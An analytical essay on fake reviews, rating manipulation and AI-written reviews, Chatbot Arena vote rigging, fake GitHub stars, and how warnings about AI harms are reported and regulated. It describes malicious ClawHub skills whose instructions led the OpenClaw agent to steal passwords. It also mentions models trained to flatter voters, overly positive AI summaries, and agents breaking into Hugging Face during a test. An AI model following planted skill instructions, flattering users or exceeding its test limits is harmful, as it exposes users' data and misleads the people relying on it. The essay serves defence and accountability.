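Fake five-star ratings add less to an app's average when it already scores well, but a small gain can move the app further up the ranking where most apps have similarly high scores. Suppose the average ratings of apps in one category follow a bell curve centred on 4.6, with half of the apps between 4.5 and 4.7. If fakes make up 15% of an average app's ratings, they add only 0.06 stars but move it from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. In a category centred on 3.5, with half of the apps between 3.0 and 4.0, the same share of fakes adds almost four times as much but moves the app only to about the 62nd percentile.

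High scores also make a real problem easier to hide. If a harm to 1 in 200 raters lowers an app's average from 4.60 to 4.58 across 100,000 ratings, about 5,000 fake five-star ratings would bring it back to 4.60.

Fake ratings are unlikely to be spread evenly across apps. If 15% of every app's ratings were fake, comparisons would suffer little because the apps would stay in the same order. But if the same number of fakes all went to a quarter of the apps, and every app had the same number of ratings, 60% of those apps' ratings would be fake. If the fakes were all five stars, an app with an honest average of 3.5 would then display 4.4 and overtake an honest competitor at 4.2.

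Fake praise does less damage to a search for written complaints. It gives analysts more reviews to read, but they can still find a credible account of a dangerous reply.

### Invented complaints and blocked warnings

If the honest ratings average *q* and a fraction *f* of all ratings are fake one-star ratings, the displayed rating falls by *f*(*q* − 1). For an app with an honest average of 4.6, the rating falls by 0.18 if 5% of all ratings are fake one-star ratings. The same number of fake five-star ratings would raise it by 0.02, a ninth as much. If the app has 1,000 honest ratings, a rival would need about 53 fake one-star ratings to lower its rating by 0.18.

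An analyst who mistook that fall for a sign of a real problem could conclude that the app had begun to harm about 1 rater in 22. Invented text can cause a false alarm that is harder to rule out. If a fake review claims that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, investigators may test the chatbot many times without learning whether the claim is true, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

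App stores try to stop review bombing, in which many people post low ratings in a short time to damage an app. Google reports that in 2025 it prevented an average drop of 0.5 stars for apps targeted this way. An app rated 4.6 would drop that much if new one-star ratings came to make up about 14% of its total.

Blocking such attacks protects honest developers, but it can also suppress a warning. If an update makes a companion app's replies cruel, thousands of users may leave one-star reviews on the same day, some of them reviewing for the first time. A filter that uses timing and account history could mistake these reviews for an organised attack. Google doesn't say how often its filter blocks sincere complaints. Regulators could ask stores to keep blocked reviews and let independent researchers examine a sample, which would help measure how many honest reviews stores block by mistake.

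### The law in Britain and the United States

Britain has explicitly banned fake reviews since April 6, 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The ban covers writing or commissioning them and hiding that a reviewer was paid. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, which probably gives app stores a duty to look for them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

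The CMA had already been investigating Google and Amazon under older consumer law. Google promised in January 2025 to do more to detect fake reviews and to penalise the businesses and people behind them, and Amazon made similar promises that June.

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans the creation, sale and purchase of fake reviews, including AI-written ones. It also bans some reviews by company insiders who hide their connection to the business. The owner of the company behind the Instant Blood Pressure app, who allegedly gave it five stars without disclosing his role, would now risk a fine, which can exceed $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it suspected of breaking the rule.

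Unlike the British law, the American rule doesn't require platforms to search for fakes. ABC News explained that the rule doesn't penalize sites for hosting fake reviews because US law doesn't hold them liable for what other people post. Amazon, Google and Yelp have voluntarily sued brokers who sell fake reviews.

The FTC also tried to act against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce a detailed review from a few words of instruction. In September 2024, ABC News reported that the FTC had alleged that some subscribers used the tool to write hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of reviews, including reviews of firms that repaired garage doors or sold imitation designer handbags. The FTC argued that the reviews contained details that users had not supplied and that would almost certainly be false. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool had legitimate uses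 and that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a false review written with it.

Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC finalized an order barring it from offering any service for generating reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. After reviewing the case in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it concluded that the complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The 2024 rule remains in force, so a business that posts invented reviews can still be fined, whichever tool it used to write them.

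## What AI-generated reviews and votes change

Any general chatbot can write fake reviews, so a business that wants them doesn't need a specialist tool like Rytr. Honest customers also use chatbots to describe real experiences, so a review that software flags as AI-written isn't necessarily fake.

By 2023, AI had made fake reviews almost free to write. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists the prices that OpenAI charged developers in 2023 and 2024. At the March 2023 price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10,000 short reviews would have cost about $7, assuming 300 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens of text for each. By July 2024, GPT-4o mini could write them for about 75 cents. Posting them is still expensive, because the forger needs accounts that the site will accept and may have to buy the product.

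Fluent writing also makes each fake review more effective, as the shopping experiment for the UK government suggested. Fake reviewers used to give themselves away by repeating phrases or writing poorly in a foreign language, but a language model can avoid both mistakes.

Separate complaints about the same fault normally support each other as warnings, but AI-generated complaints can remove that support. Suppose any one complaint about a dangerous reply has a 30% chance of being false. If three strangers wrote independently, the chance that all three complaints are false is 0.3³, or about 3%. If one person wrote all three with a chatbot, the chance is still 30%. Three different writing styles are no longer fair evidence of three writers, because one person can use a chatbot to produce them all.

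### Honest reviews written with AI

Someone who isn't confident in English may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review of an app that lost their work. The review is honest, and the US ban on AI-written fake reviews doesn't cover it. But the chatbot can still spoil it by removing the odd details that make it useful or by adding something the customer never said.

Suppose a store has 850 honest reviews and 150 fake ones. Customers used AI to polish 20% of the honest reviews, and forgers used it to write half of the fake ones. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag 170 honest reviews and 75 fake ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged reviews would be honest, and the detector would miss half of the fakes.

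### Whether people and software can tell

Meng, Harvey and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested whether 288 UK adults could tell AI-written product reviews from Amazon reviews (*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 2025). Each participant read 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rest, with instructions to imitate the varied length, casual tone and small mistakes of ordinary reviews. Participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

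Participants recognised 35.8% of the fakes but also called 34.2% of the real reviews fake, so their suspicion was almost no evidence that a review was fake. If 15% of a store's reviews were AI-written fakes, about 15.6% of the reviews these readers distrusted would be fake. Participants rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average. Those more familiar with language models were no better at spotting fakes.

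Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven language models, including o1 itself. The models were right 36–50% of the time and caught only 9% of the fakes. One, Grok-3, labelled every review as real. These were general chatbots following a simple instruction, so software trained for the task might do better.

Other experiments on people have produced similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier research, provides the figures for restaurant reviews, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) provides those for self-descriptions.

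| Who judged | What they read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 288 UK adults | Product reviews | 50.8% |
| 7 language models | The same product reviews | 36–50% |
| 151 online consumers | Restaurant reviews | 53.2% |
| 4,600 people in six experiments | Self-descriptions | 50–52% |

Some people can identify AI writing much better in longer texts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the passages that revealed it. The paper also examines Amazon customers who accuse books of being AI-written, but does not establish whether they recognise AI text or only suspect it. An honest reviewer with a polished style could face the same accusation.

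The Nottingham experiment used only 25 fakes, all from one model that newer ones have since surpassed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on academic peer reviews, including some written by newer models. The commercial detector Pangram flagged more than 90% of the reviews that AI wrote with little or no human input, and none that people wrote without AI. Free, open-source detectors failed on text from newer models. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, also classified some human reviews as AI-generated because the writers had used AI to polish them.

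Pangram's success may not carry over to app stores, because product reviews are short. If each word gives a detector a little independent evidence, its ability to separate AI from human text grows with the square root of the number of words. The average Trustpilot review in Lerman and colleagues' data has 33 words. At that rate, a detector would separate AI from human reviews of that length less than a third as well as it would 400-word texts. Pooling a dozen reviews from one account or campaign could make up the difference, but would require first identifying which reviews belong together.

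### AI-written reviews in use

In August 2024, DoubleVerify, which detects advertising fraud, reported an early measurement of AI-written app reviews. According to Lazzaro, it had found tens of thousands of them supporting thousands of malicious apps, and more than three times as many apps with such reviews as in the same period of 2023. Many of the malicious apps targeted older people with magnifying glasses and flashlights, or children with promises of free coins in popular games. DoubleVerify also found a significant number of AI-written reviews for an app called My AI Chatbot on Google Play.

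Some of these reviews contained the phrase "I am a language model". Others looked genuine individually, and DoubleVerify noticed their repeated phrases only by comparing a very large number of reviews. It also suggested watching for apps with about 90% five-star ratings, 10% one-star and nothing in between, though honest ratings cluster at the extremes too. MediaPost's *AI-Generated Fake Reviews Found Across App Stores* reports that DoubleVerify judged half of one streaming app's reviews to be fake. The company hasn't said what share of all apps had AI-written reviews, and the threefold rise may partly reflect a more thorough search.

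In *AI-Powered Ad Fraud Surge* (2025), DoubleVerify described a further sharp rise in fraudulent apps, many of them built with AI. Some fake reviews were still careless. 9to5Mac reported that one game's reviews included five-star praise for "professional software".

Trustpilot has also been removing more fake reviews. It removed 6.1% of submitted reviews as fake in 2023 and 7.4% in 2024, according to TechInformed. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) put the figure for 2025 at 11%, or 7.8 million reviews, and reported that software made 91% of the removals. The rise could come from more fraud, better detection or both. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

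Lerman and colleagues looked for effects of AI without trying to identify individual AI-written reviews. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. Trustpilot had verified about 60% of these by linking them to a confirmed transaction or experience. If forgers use language models, a better or cheaper model should affect unverified reviews more than verified ones. They therefore compared both types in the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price.

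Verified reviews barely changed. Relative to them, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect was strongest three to five days after the date and came from new models, not price cuts, which makes sense if writing reviews with AI was already almost free. About 560,000 unverified reviews appeared in the ten weeks after these dates, so a rise of 0.34 points would mean roughly 1,900 extra one-star reviews. This figure is approximate because the researchers averaged each company's daily figures instead of weighting every review equally.

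The study's preferred explanation is that companies used AI to attack competitors. Trustpilot may also catch fake praise more often than fake complaints, which would leave more fake complaints in the data. The evidence that AI was involved rests on timing, since the wording of the reviews did not become measurably more similar. The study can't show how common AI-written reviews are overall.

Still, people in the Nottingham experiment found fake reviews harder to recognise when the ratings were lower, which is worrying for anyone who searches complaints for warnings.

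### Votes that rank chatbots

People who want to compare AI models often look at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks them by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. If models A and B have scores *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, the expected probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

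A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Like a thumbs-up, each vote records which answer pleased the visitor.

Developers can raise a model's score without fake votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena contests involving 243 models. They found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

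Private testing can inflate a published score because chance affects every result. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 10 points too high on average.

Google and OpenAI had also received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the Arena's data, which they could use to learn what voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model to too few voters.

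LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of votes. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

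The operator's answer about the size of the luck effect is good, but new votes don't correct the score of a model trained to please voters. If people prefer flattering answers, a model trained on their votes can keep a high score indefinitely.

Dishonest votes are a separate risk. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. The study did not interfere with the live site and concluded that the defences it tried needed more work.

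### Stars and downloads for AI software

Programmers choosing AI software often look at its stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is a bookmark or a sign of approval, and some people sell them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) examined GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 and found six million suspicious stars, just under 2% of all stars given in that period. It also identified 18,617 projects that had probably benefited from organised campaigns.

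GitHub prohibits bought stars, but in July 2024 about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. Most of the projects with campaigns had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and Hao He and colleagues believe they were probably disguised malware. About 90% of the projects with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Among those still online, AI and language-model projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

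Buying stars may not attract many users. For *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), Shen, Sood and Weitzel bought stars for a random selection of new software packages and inflated the download counts of others. Neither had a detectable effect on later downloads. The manipulation was modest, and the researchers warned that the danger could be greater where AI agents choose software with less human scrutiny.

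OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026, can install add-ons called skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. A skill contains instructions that the agent follows, sometimes with access to the user's files and passwords. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones, then stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. Users had little besides popularity to judge a skill by, because ClawHub did not verify who published it.

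In March, researchers at the security company Silverfort showed that a flaw in the ClawHub marketplace let outsiders inflate download counts. Their test skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. Rankiteo's *ClawHub Vulnerability Let Attackers Manipulate Rankings to Become the #1 Skill* reports that OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours of learning about it.

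ClawHub had also begun scanning skills for malware after the February findings, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Genuine popularity may not be a very useful safety signal either. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 47% of downloads. Once they allowed for a skill's age and when it was created, its download count did not reliably predict whether it would stay listed. Publishers can withdraw a skill for harmless reasons, so this is only indirect evidence about safety.

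### Comments sent to public authorities

Government agencies also invite comments from the public, usually without asking for proof of identity. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments received, and then withdrew them. People who read a sample did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments.

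AI-generated complaints could also distort complaint systems. The Federal Trade Commission's first release of complaints about ChatGPT covered about a year and contained 93, so a hundred invented ones would have outnumbered them. An agency that reads each complaint and contacts the sender can cope better than one that counts complaints by topic.

### Defences

Fluent text defeats some defences and leaves others intact. Most of them also make it harder for honest people to report a problem.

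| Defence | Effectiveness against fluent fakes | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of purchase | Good, unless the seller gives the product away | Excludes victims who aren't customers |
| Account history | Moderate, since AI can write a believable past | Puts first-time reviewers under suspicion |
| Network analysis | Good against groups that act together repeatedly | Can suppress a sincere wave of complaints |
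| Identity checks | Good, unless people lend or sell their identities | Deters people with something private to report |
| Text detection | Poor for short reviews | Penalises people who used AI to write |

Meng and colleagues argue that review sites now need trustworthy proof of purchase. Such proof would stop someone from posting thousands of reviews of an expensive product without buying it. But Osborne (2026) explains in *Five Stars Only* that sellers already offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews. Reviewers who accept a free product may still be able to show a genuine order. The protection is even weaker for a free chatbot, because downloading it costs nothing.

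Counting only verified reviews would also remove many complaints. In Lerman and colleagues' data, unverified reviews were about one star lower than verified ones even before OpenAI's announcements. Unverified reviews made up 40% of the total, so excluding them would raise the average by roughly 0.4 stars. Some of the difference may come from fraud, but dissatisfied customers may also prefer anonymity, and businesses may encourage happy customers to leave verified reviews.

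Checking an account's history has a similar drawback. More than 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025, when the site received about 71 million submissions. A filter that flagged first-time reviewers would flag about a third of all reviews, including those from people who joined only because something had gone badly wrong.

Network analysis looks for accounts that repeatedly review the same products at about the same time. It doesn't depend on wording, so better-written reviews don't defeat it. In the UK government's study, shared reviewers helped to identify suspicious products, while the wording added nothing. Hao He and colleagues used a similar method to find 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign on GitHub.

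Network analysis works less well on small campaigns, and its mistakes can hurt innocent people. Hao He and colleagues ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. They noted that even 99% precision would mean wrongly accusing about 180 projects, and said their evidence alone could not justify punishing anyone. Platforms can check further using information outsiders don't have, such as IP addresses.

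Identity checks make more sense for people who publish software than for people who complain about it. A ClawHub publisher asks others to give a program access to their computers, so users have good reason to want a verified name. A reviewer may be describing a suicidal crisis or sexual harassment, and even if the site hides the reviewer's name from readers, the reviewer still has to trust the site with it.

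Suppose an app would attract 20 honest reports of a harm and 30 invented ones, and that identity checks deter 60% of the honest reporters and 90% of the forgers. That leaves 8 honest reports and 3 invented ones. The remaining reports are more reliable, but 12 honest ones are lost. If there had been only one honest reporter, the checks would probably have deterred them.

When a report describes a serious harm, investigators can check whether the event happened instead of who wrote the report. If a user reports a reply from inside a chatbot, the developer can look up the conversation and confirm that the exchange took place, however the user wrote the complaint. Outside investigators usually can't see the developer's records, but if they receive the full conversation, they can at least try the same questions on the same version of the chatbot. Neither check requires the user to publish their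 name.

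## Whether warnings lead to correction

A developer can check a complaint against its own conversation records in minutes, but only if the complaint reaches someone who wants to know whether it is true. A store may rank an honest warning so low that nobody reads it. An AI summary may omit it, a moderator may remove it, or it may reach someone with no duty to act.

### Ranking and AI summaries

Suppose 1 in 200 reviews of a companion app describes a serious harm. A shopper who reads ten reviews chosen at random has about a 5% chance of seeing one of them. If the store sorts reviews by "helpful" votes, a warning about last week's update starts near the bottom because older reviews have had longer to collect votes.

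Many sites now place an AI-written summary above the reviews, and some readers will read only that. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels, written between November 2024 and October 2025. They measured tone with VADER, software that scores a text by its words from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

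The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. It was about 0.45 for poor hotels and about 0.2 for good ones. Quan and Shen suggest that language models are trained to sound helpful and default to doing so when the reviews contain little useful information. They argue that the summaries may meet the Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception, because they could mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice.

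Part of the gap may come from VADER itself. The software adds up the scores of a text's positive and negative words to get a total *S*, then converts it:

score = *S* / √(*S*² + 15)

A short review with two positive words worth 2 points each has an *S* of 4 and scores 0.72. A text with eight such words scores 0.97, even if its author was no more enthusiastic. A summary that contains more positive words than a typical review will therefore score higher. Since the summaries averaged close to the maximum score, the gap was bound to be largest where the reviews scored lowest. Quan and Shen acknowledge that they relied on VADER and studied one platform at one point in time.

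The study measured the tone of summaries, not whether they kept particular complaints. A summary could be as negative as the reviews and still omit the only report of a gas leak. Apple says its App Store summaries use language models to extract points from the reviews, group them into topics and choose among the topics mainly by popularity, with some allowance for balance and freshness. That is a sensible way to tell shoppers what most customers think, but it would usually leave out a harm reported in 1 review in 200. A store could fix this by reserving a line of the summary for reports of injury or danger, however rare.

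### Safety reviews on Airbnb

Platforms also have a financial reason to hide warnings. Culotta, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, studied how large that incentive might be. They analysed 4.8 million guest reviews from five US cities from 2015 to 2019, according to INFORMS's *Airbnb Safety Reviews Can Turn Off Some*. Only 0.5% raised a safety concern, and nearly half of those were about the neighbourhood rather than the property. The neighbourhood warnings tended to match official crime statistics, so they were informative.

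Euronews (2025) reported that after an Airbnb listing received any kind of safety review, its occupancy fell by 1.5–2.4% and its average nightly price by about 1.5%. Together, those falls would cut the host's revenue by 3–4%, and Airbnb's fees with it. Travellers who had experienced a neighbourhood safety problem were 60% less likely to book through Airbnb again.

In December 2019, Airbnb adopted a policy that allowed it to remove some reviews about neighbourhood safety. Culotta and colleagues could not tell how Airbnb applied the policy or show that it suppressed warnings, so they simulated what would happen if every neighbourhood warning disappeared. In the simulation, Airbnb's revenue rose and bookings shifted towards the listings that the warnings had hurt. In an early draft, they concluded that guests would be worse off. In the published version, they concluded only that guests could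 be worse off if they don't adjust their beliefs.

Culotta and colleagues point out two things that weaken the incentive to hide warnings. Guests who know that the warnings have been removed may assume an average level of risk everywhere, and guests who have a frightening stay learn from it. App stores may have a similar incentive to hide warnings, because they take a commission on many subscriptions. But customers learn from a bad experience only when they recognise the harm, so a store would lose least by hiding warnings about the harms that customers are least able to discover.

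### Fraudulent apps in Apple's store

Moderators can also remove a harmful app without stopping the people behind it. *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) describes apps that imitated Meta's tool for managing Facebook ads. They were not AI products, but AI apps go through the same store and review process.

Apple approved the apps as harmless tools, such as a shop ledger or a collection of quotes. The fraudsters then switched on a hidden part of each app from their own server, which required no update and so no new review. The hidden part opened Facebook's real login page and copied the data that keeps a user logged in. When Saleh, a security researcher, tried one of the apps with a test account in 2025, the account lost its advertising tools within two to four hours.

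Saleh reported the scheme to Apple in July 2025, with samples of the apps, recordings and captures of their network traffic. Apple removed the apps one at a time. In August its Product Security team closed the report, saying that malicious apps were outside its scope and that a separate team dealt with repeat offenders, according to a 9to5Mac article quoted in Tsai (2026), *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*.

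In November 2026, Saleh found 19 new apps of the same kind, released within 12 days. Two had appeared as the top ad in Apple's search results for "ads manager", above Meta's real app. One of these was two weeks old and had no ratings, so a shopper who looked for bad reviews would have found none. Saleh published the findings on December 1, and Apple had removed all 19 apps by the next day.

Both times, Apple acted on the apps it was told about but did not stop the method. It had seen something similar in 2022, when it removed a fake Facebook ads manager that had entered the store as a simple document manager (Tsai, *Facebook Ads Manager Scam Removed From App Store*). Apple's October 2026 rule changes were partly aimed at "bait-and-switch" apps (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Developers who hide features can lose their accounts. But Heer (2026),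 in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, points out that the rule against hidden features wasn't new, and that each fake came from a different developer account. Such a developer loses little when Apple bans one account.

This is mostly one researcher's account, and nobody outside Apple knows how many people downloaded the apps or how the company handles a typical report. Apple told the consumer group Which? in response to a different case that it doesn't tolerate fraud in its store. Publicity seems to help, though most people with a complaint can't count on a journalist's interest. Apple also removed a nudify app after WIRED asked about it, 9to5Mac reported.

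Developers' own responses vary just as widely. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days, while complaints about sexual harassment by Replika went on for years. The law set no deadline in either case.

### Legal duties to report

Medicine does set deadlines for reporting harm. A US drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, whether the information comes from a doctor, a patient or a foreign study. A single letter from a patient can be enough to require a report. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. Patients and doctors can also report directly to the FDA, which publishes data from both the drug and device reporting systems.

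Companies don't always comply with reporting rules. In 2015, Paul Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of drug companies' reports of serious and unexpected side effects reached the FDA late, and that reports involving a death were more likely to be late. A legal duty to report also can't help if the company never hears of the harm, which is one reason most side effects go unreported. The device rules cover an AI product only if it counts as a medical device, which companion apps generally don't.

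The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, CalMatters (2025) reported.

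SB 53 covers few of the harms that users complain about. It lists four kinds of critical incident. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second and third are death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, or by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A chatbot that told a delusional man to stop taking his medication would probably not qualify.

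Members of the public can also submit reports, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES doesn't have to start publishing annual anonymised summaries until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell what it has received or done.

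The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty, but it has had little practical effect so far. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, exam marking or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days. Most companion apps would fall outside the high-risk category.

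The European Commission originally expected these reports to begin in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment has since postponed the obligations for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI in products such as lifts and toys to August 2, 2028. Orrick gives no separate date for Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties of the high-risk regime that lawmakers agreed to delay.

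Since August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

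| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities or, for some systems, the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Probably not in practice |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes |
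| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Yes |
| US device rules | Manufacturers (hospitals and importers have similar duties) | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Yes |
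| US drug rules | Drug companies | Serious and unexpected side effects | FDA | 15 days | Yes |

Bans can also prompt correction, because an authority can enforce them without waiting for the developer to report an incident. The amendment to the AI Act bans nudify apps from December 2, 2026. The ban includes AI systems that foreseeably produce the same kind of images because they lack reasonable safeguards.

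### Incident databases and flaw reports

Public databases record AI harms whether or not the law requires a report. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project whose editors check submissions and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage. Both let regulators and buyers search for past problems.

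Neither database can require a developer to reply. Both depend heavily on the press, so they are likely to miss private harms that never become news. The Commission wants its Article 73 guidance to fit with the OECD's reporting framework, which could eventually make official reports and public records easier to compare.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes how people could report flaws in AI systems, whether or not the flaws have hurt anyone. People reporting a flaw would use a standard form to identify the system and explain how to reproduce the problem. Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

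The second proposal addresses what happened to Saleh, whose evidence went to a team that considered malicious apps someone else's responsibility. It borrows from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report bugs and sometimes paid them. It works better for faults that a tester can reproduce quickly than for dependence that develops over months of private conversation.

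### A feedback channel designed for safety

A channel for victims would have to do more, but other industries already use most of its parts. It would start with a specific question, such as "Did this product hurt you or anyone else?", and then ask what happened, when, and in which version. Specific questions bring in more reports. In a 2006 trial, Stephen Bent and colleagues asked 214 men who had been taking a placebo about side effects. Of those given a checklist, 77% reported at least one, compared with 13–14% of those asked an open question. A checklist therefore also collects many problems that the product didn't cause, so somebody has to investigate the reports before drawing conclusions.

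People who don't use the product also need to be able to report problems, without an account or proof of purchase. SaferProducts.gov, a US government site for dangerous consumer goods, accepts reports from victims, relatives, doctors and others. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new frontier model. That might have helped the mother in Utah who couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI, but the law doesn't require developers to reply.

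Next, the form would ask permission to examine the relevant conversation. The person reporting could choose which part to share and with whom. Investigators would depend less on tracking people down for an interview, which New York's health department seldom managed with the Yelp reviewers who described food poisoning. A parent can't consent for an adult child, so the developer could preserve the child's conversation unread until the child agreed or a court ordered its release. This part of the design has the least evidence, because food and drug investigators seldom have a complete record of what the product did.

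Someone other than the developer should then sort the reports. US aviation has long worked this way. Pilots and other staff send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which neither regulates nor runs airlines. Its analysts remove identifying details and alert the authorities to hazards. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly, so staff have a reason to be frank. For AI products, an independent team could use software to group similar reports, but people should read any that mention death, self-harm or a child.

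Both the sorting team and the developer would need deadlines. SaferProducts.gov aims to send each report to the manufacturer within five working days and normally publishes it ten working days later, along with any comments the manufacturer wants to include. An AI channel could use SB 53's limits of 24 hours for imminent danger and 15 days for other serious harm. Within that time, the developer would have to tell the person who reported the problem what it had found and what it would change. The developer may not be able to repair a model in 15 days, but it could warn users or switch off a feature.

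Finally, the independent body would publish, for each product, how many reports it received, how many it confirmed, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took. It should also count reports that the developer closed as out of scope, so that a developer can't improve its record by closing more reports that way. Publication can affect sales. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after a US financial regulator published complaints about mortgages, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more complaints.

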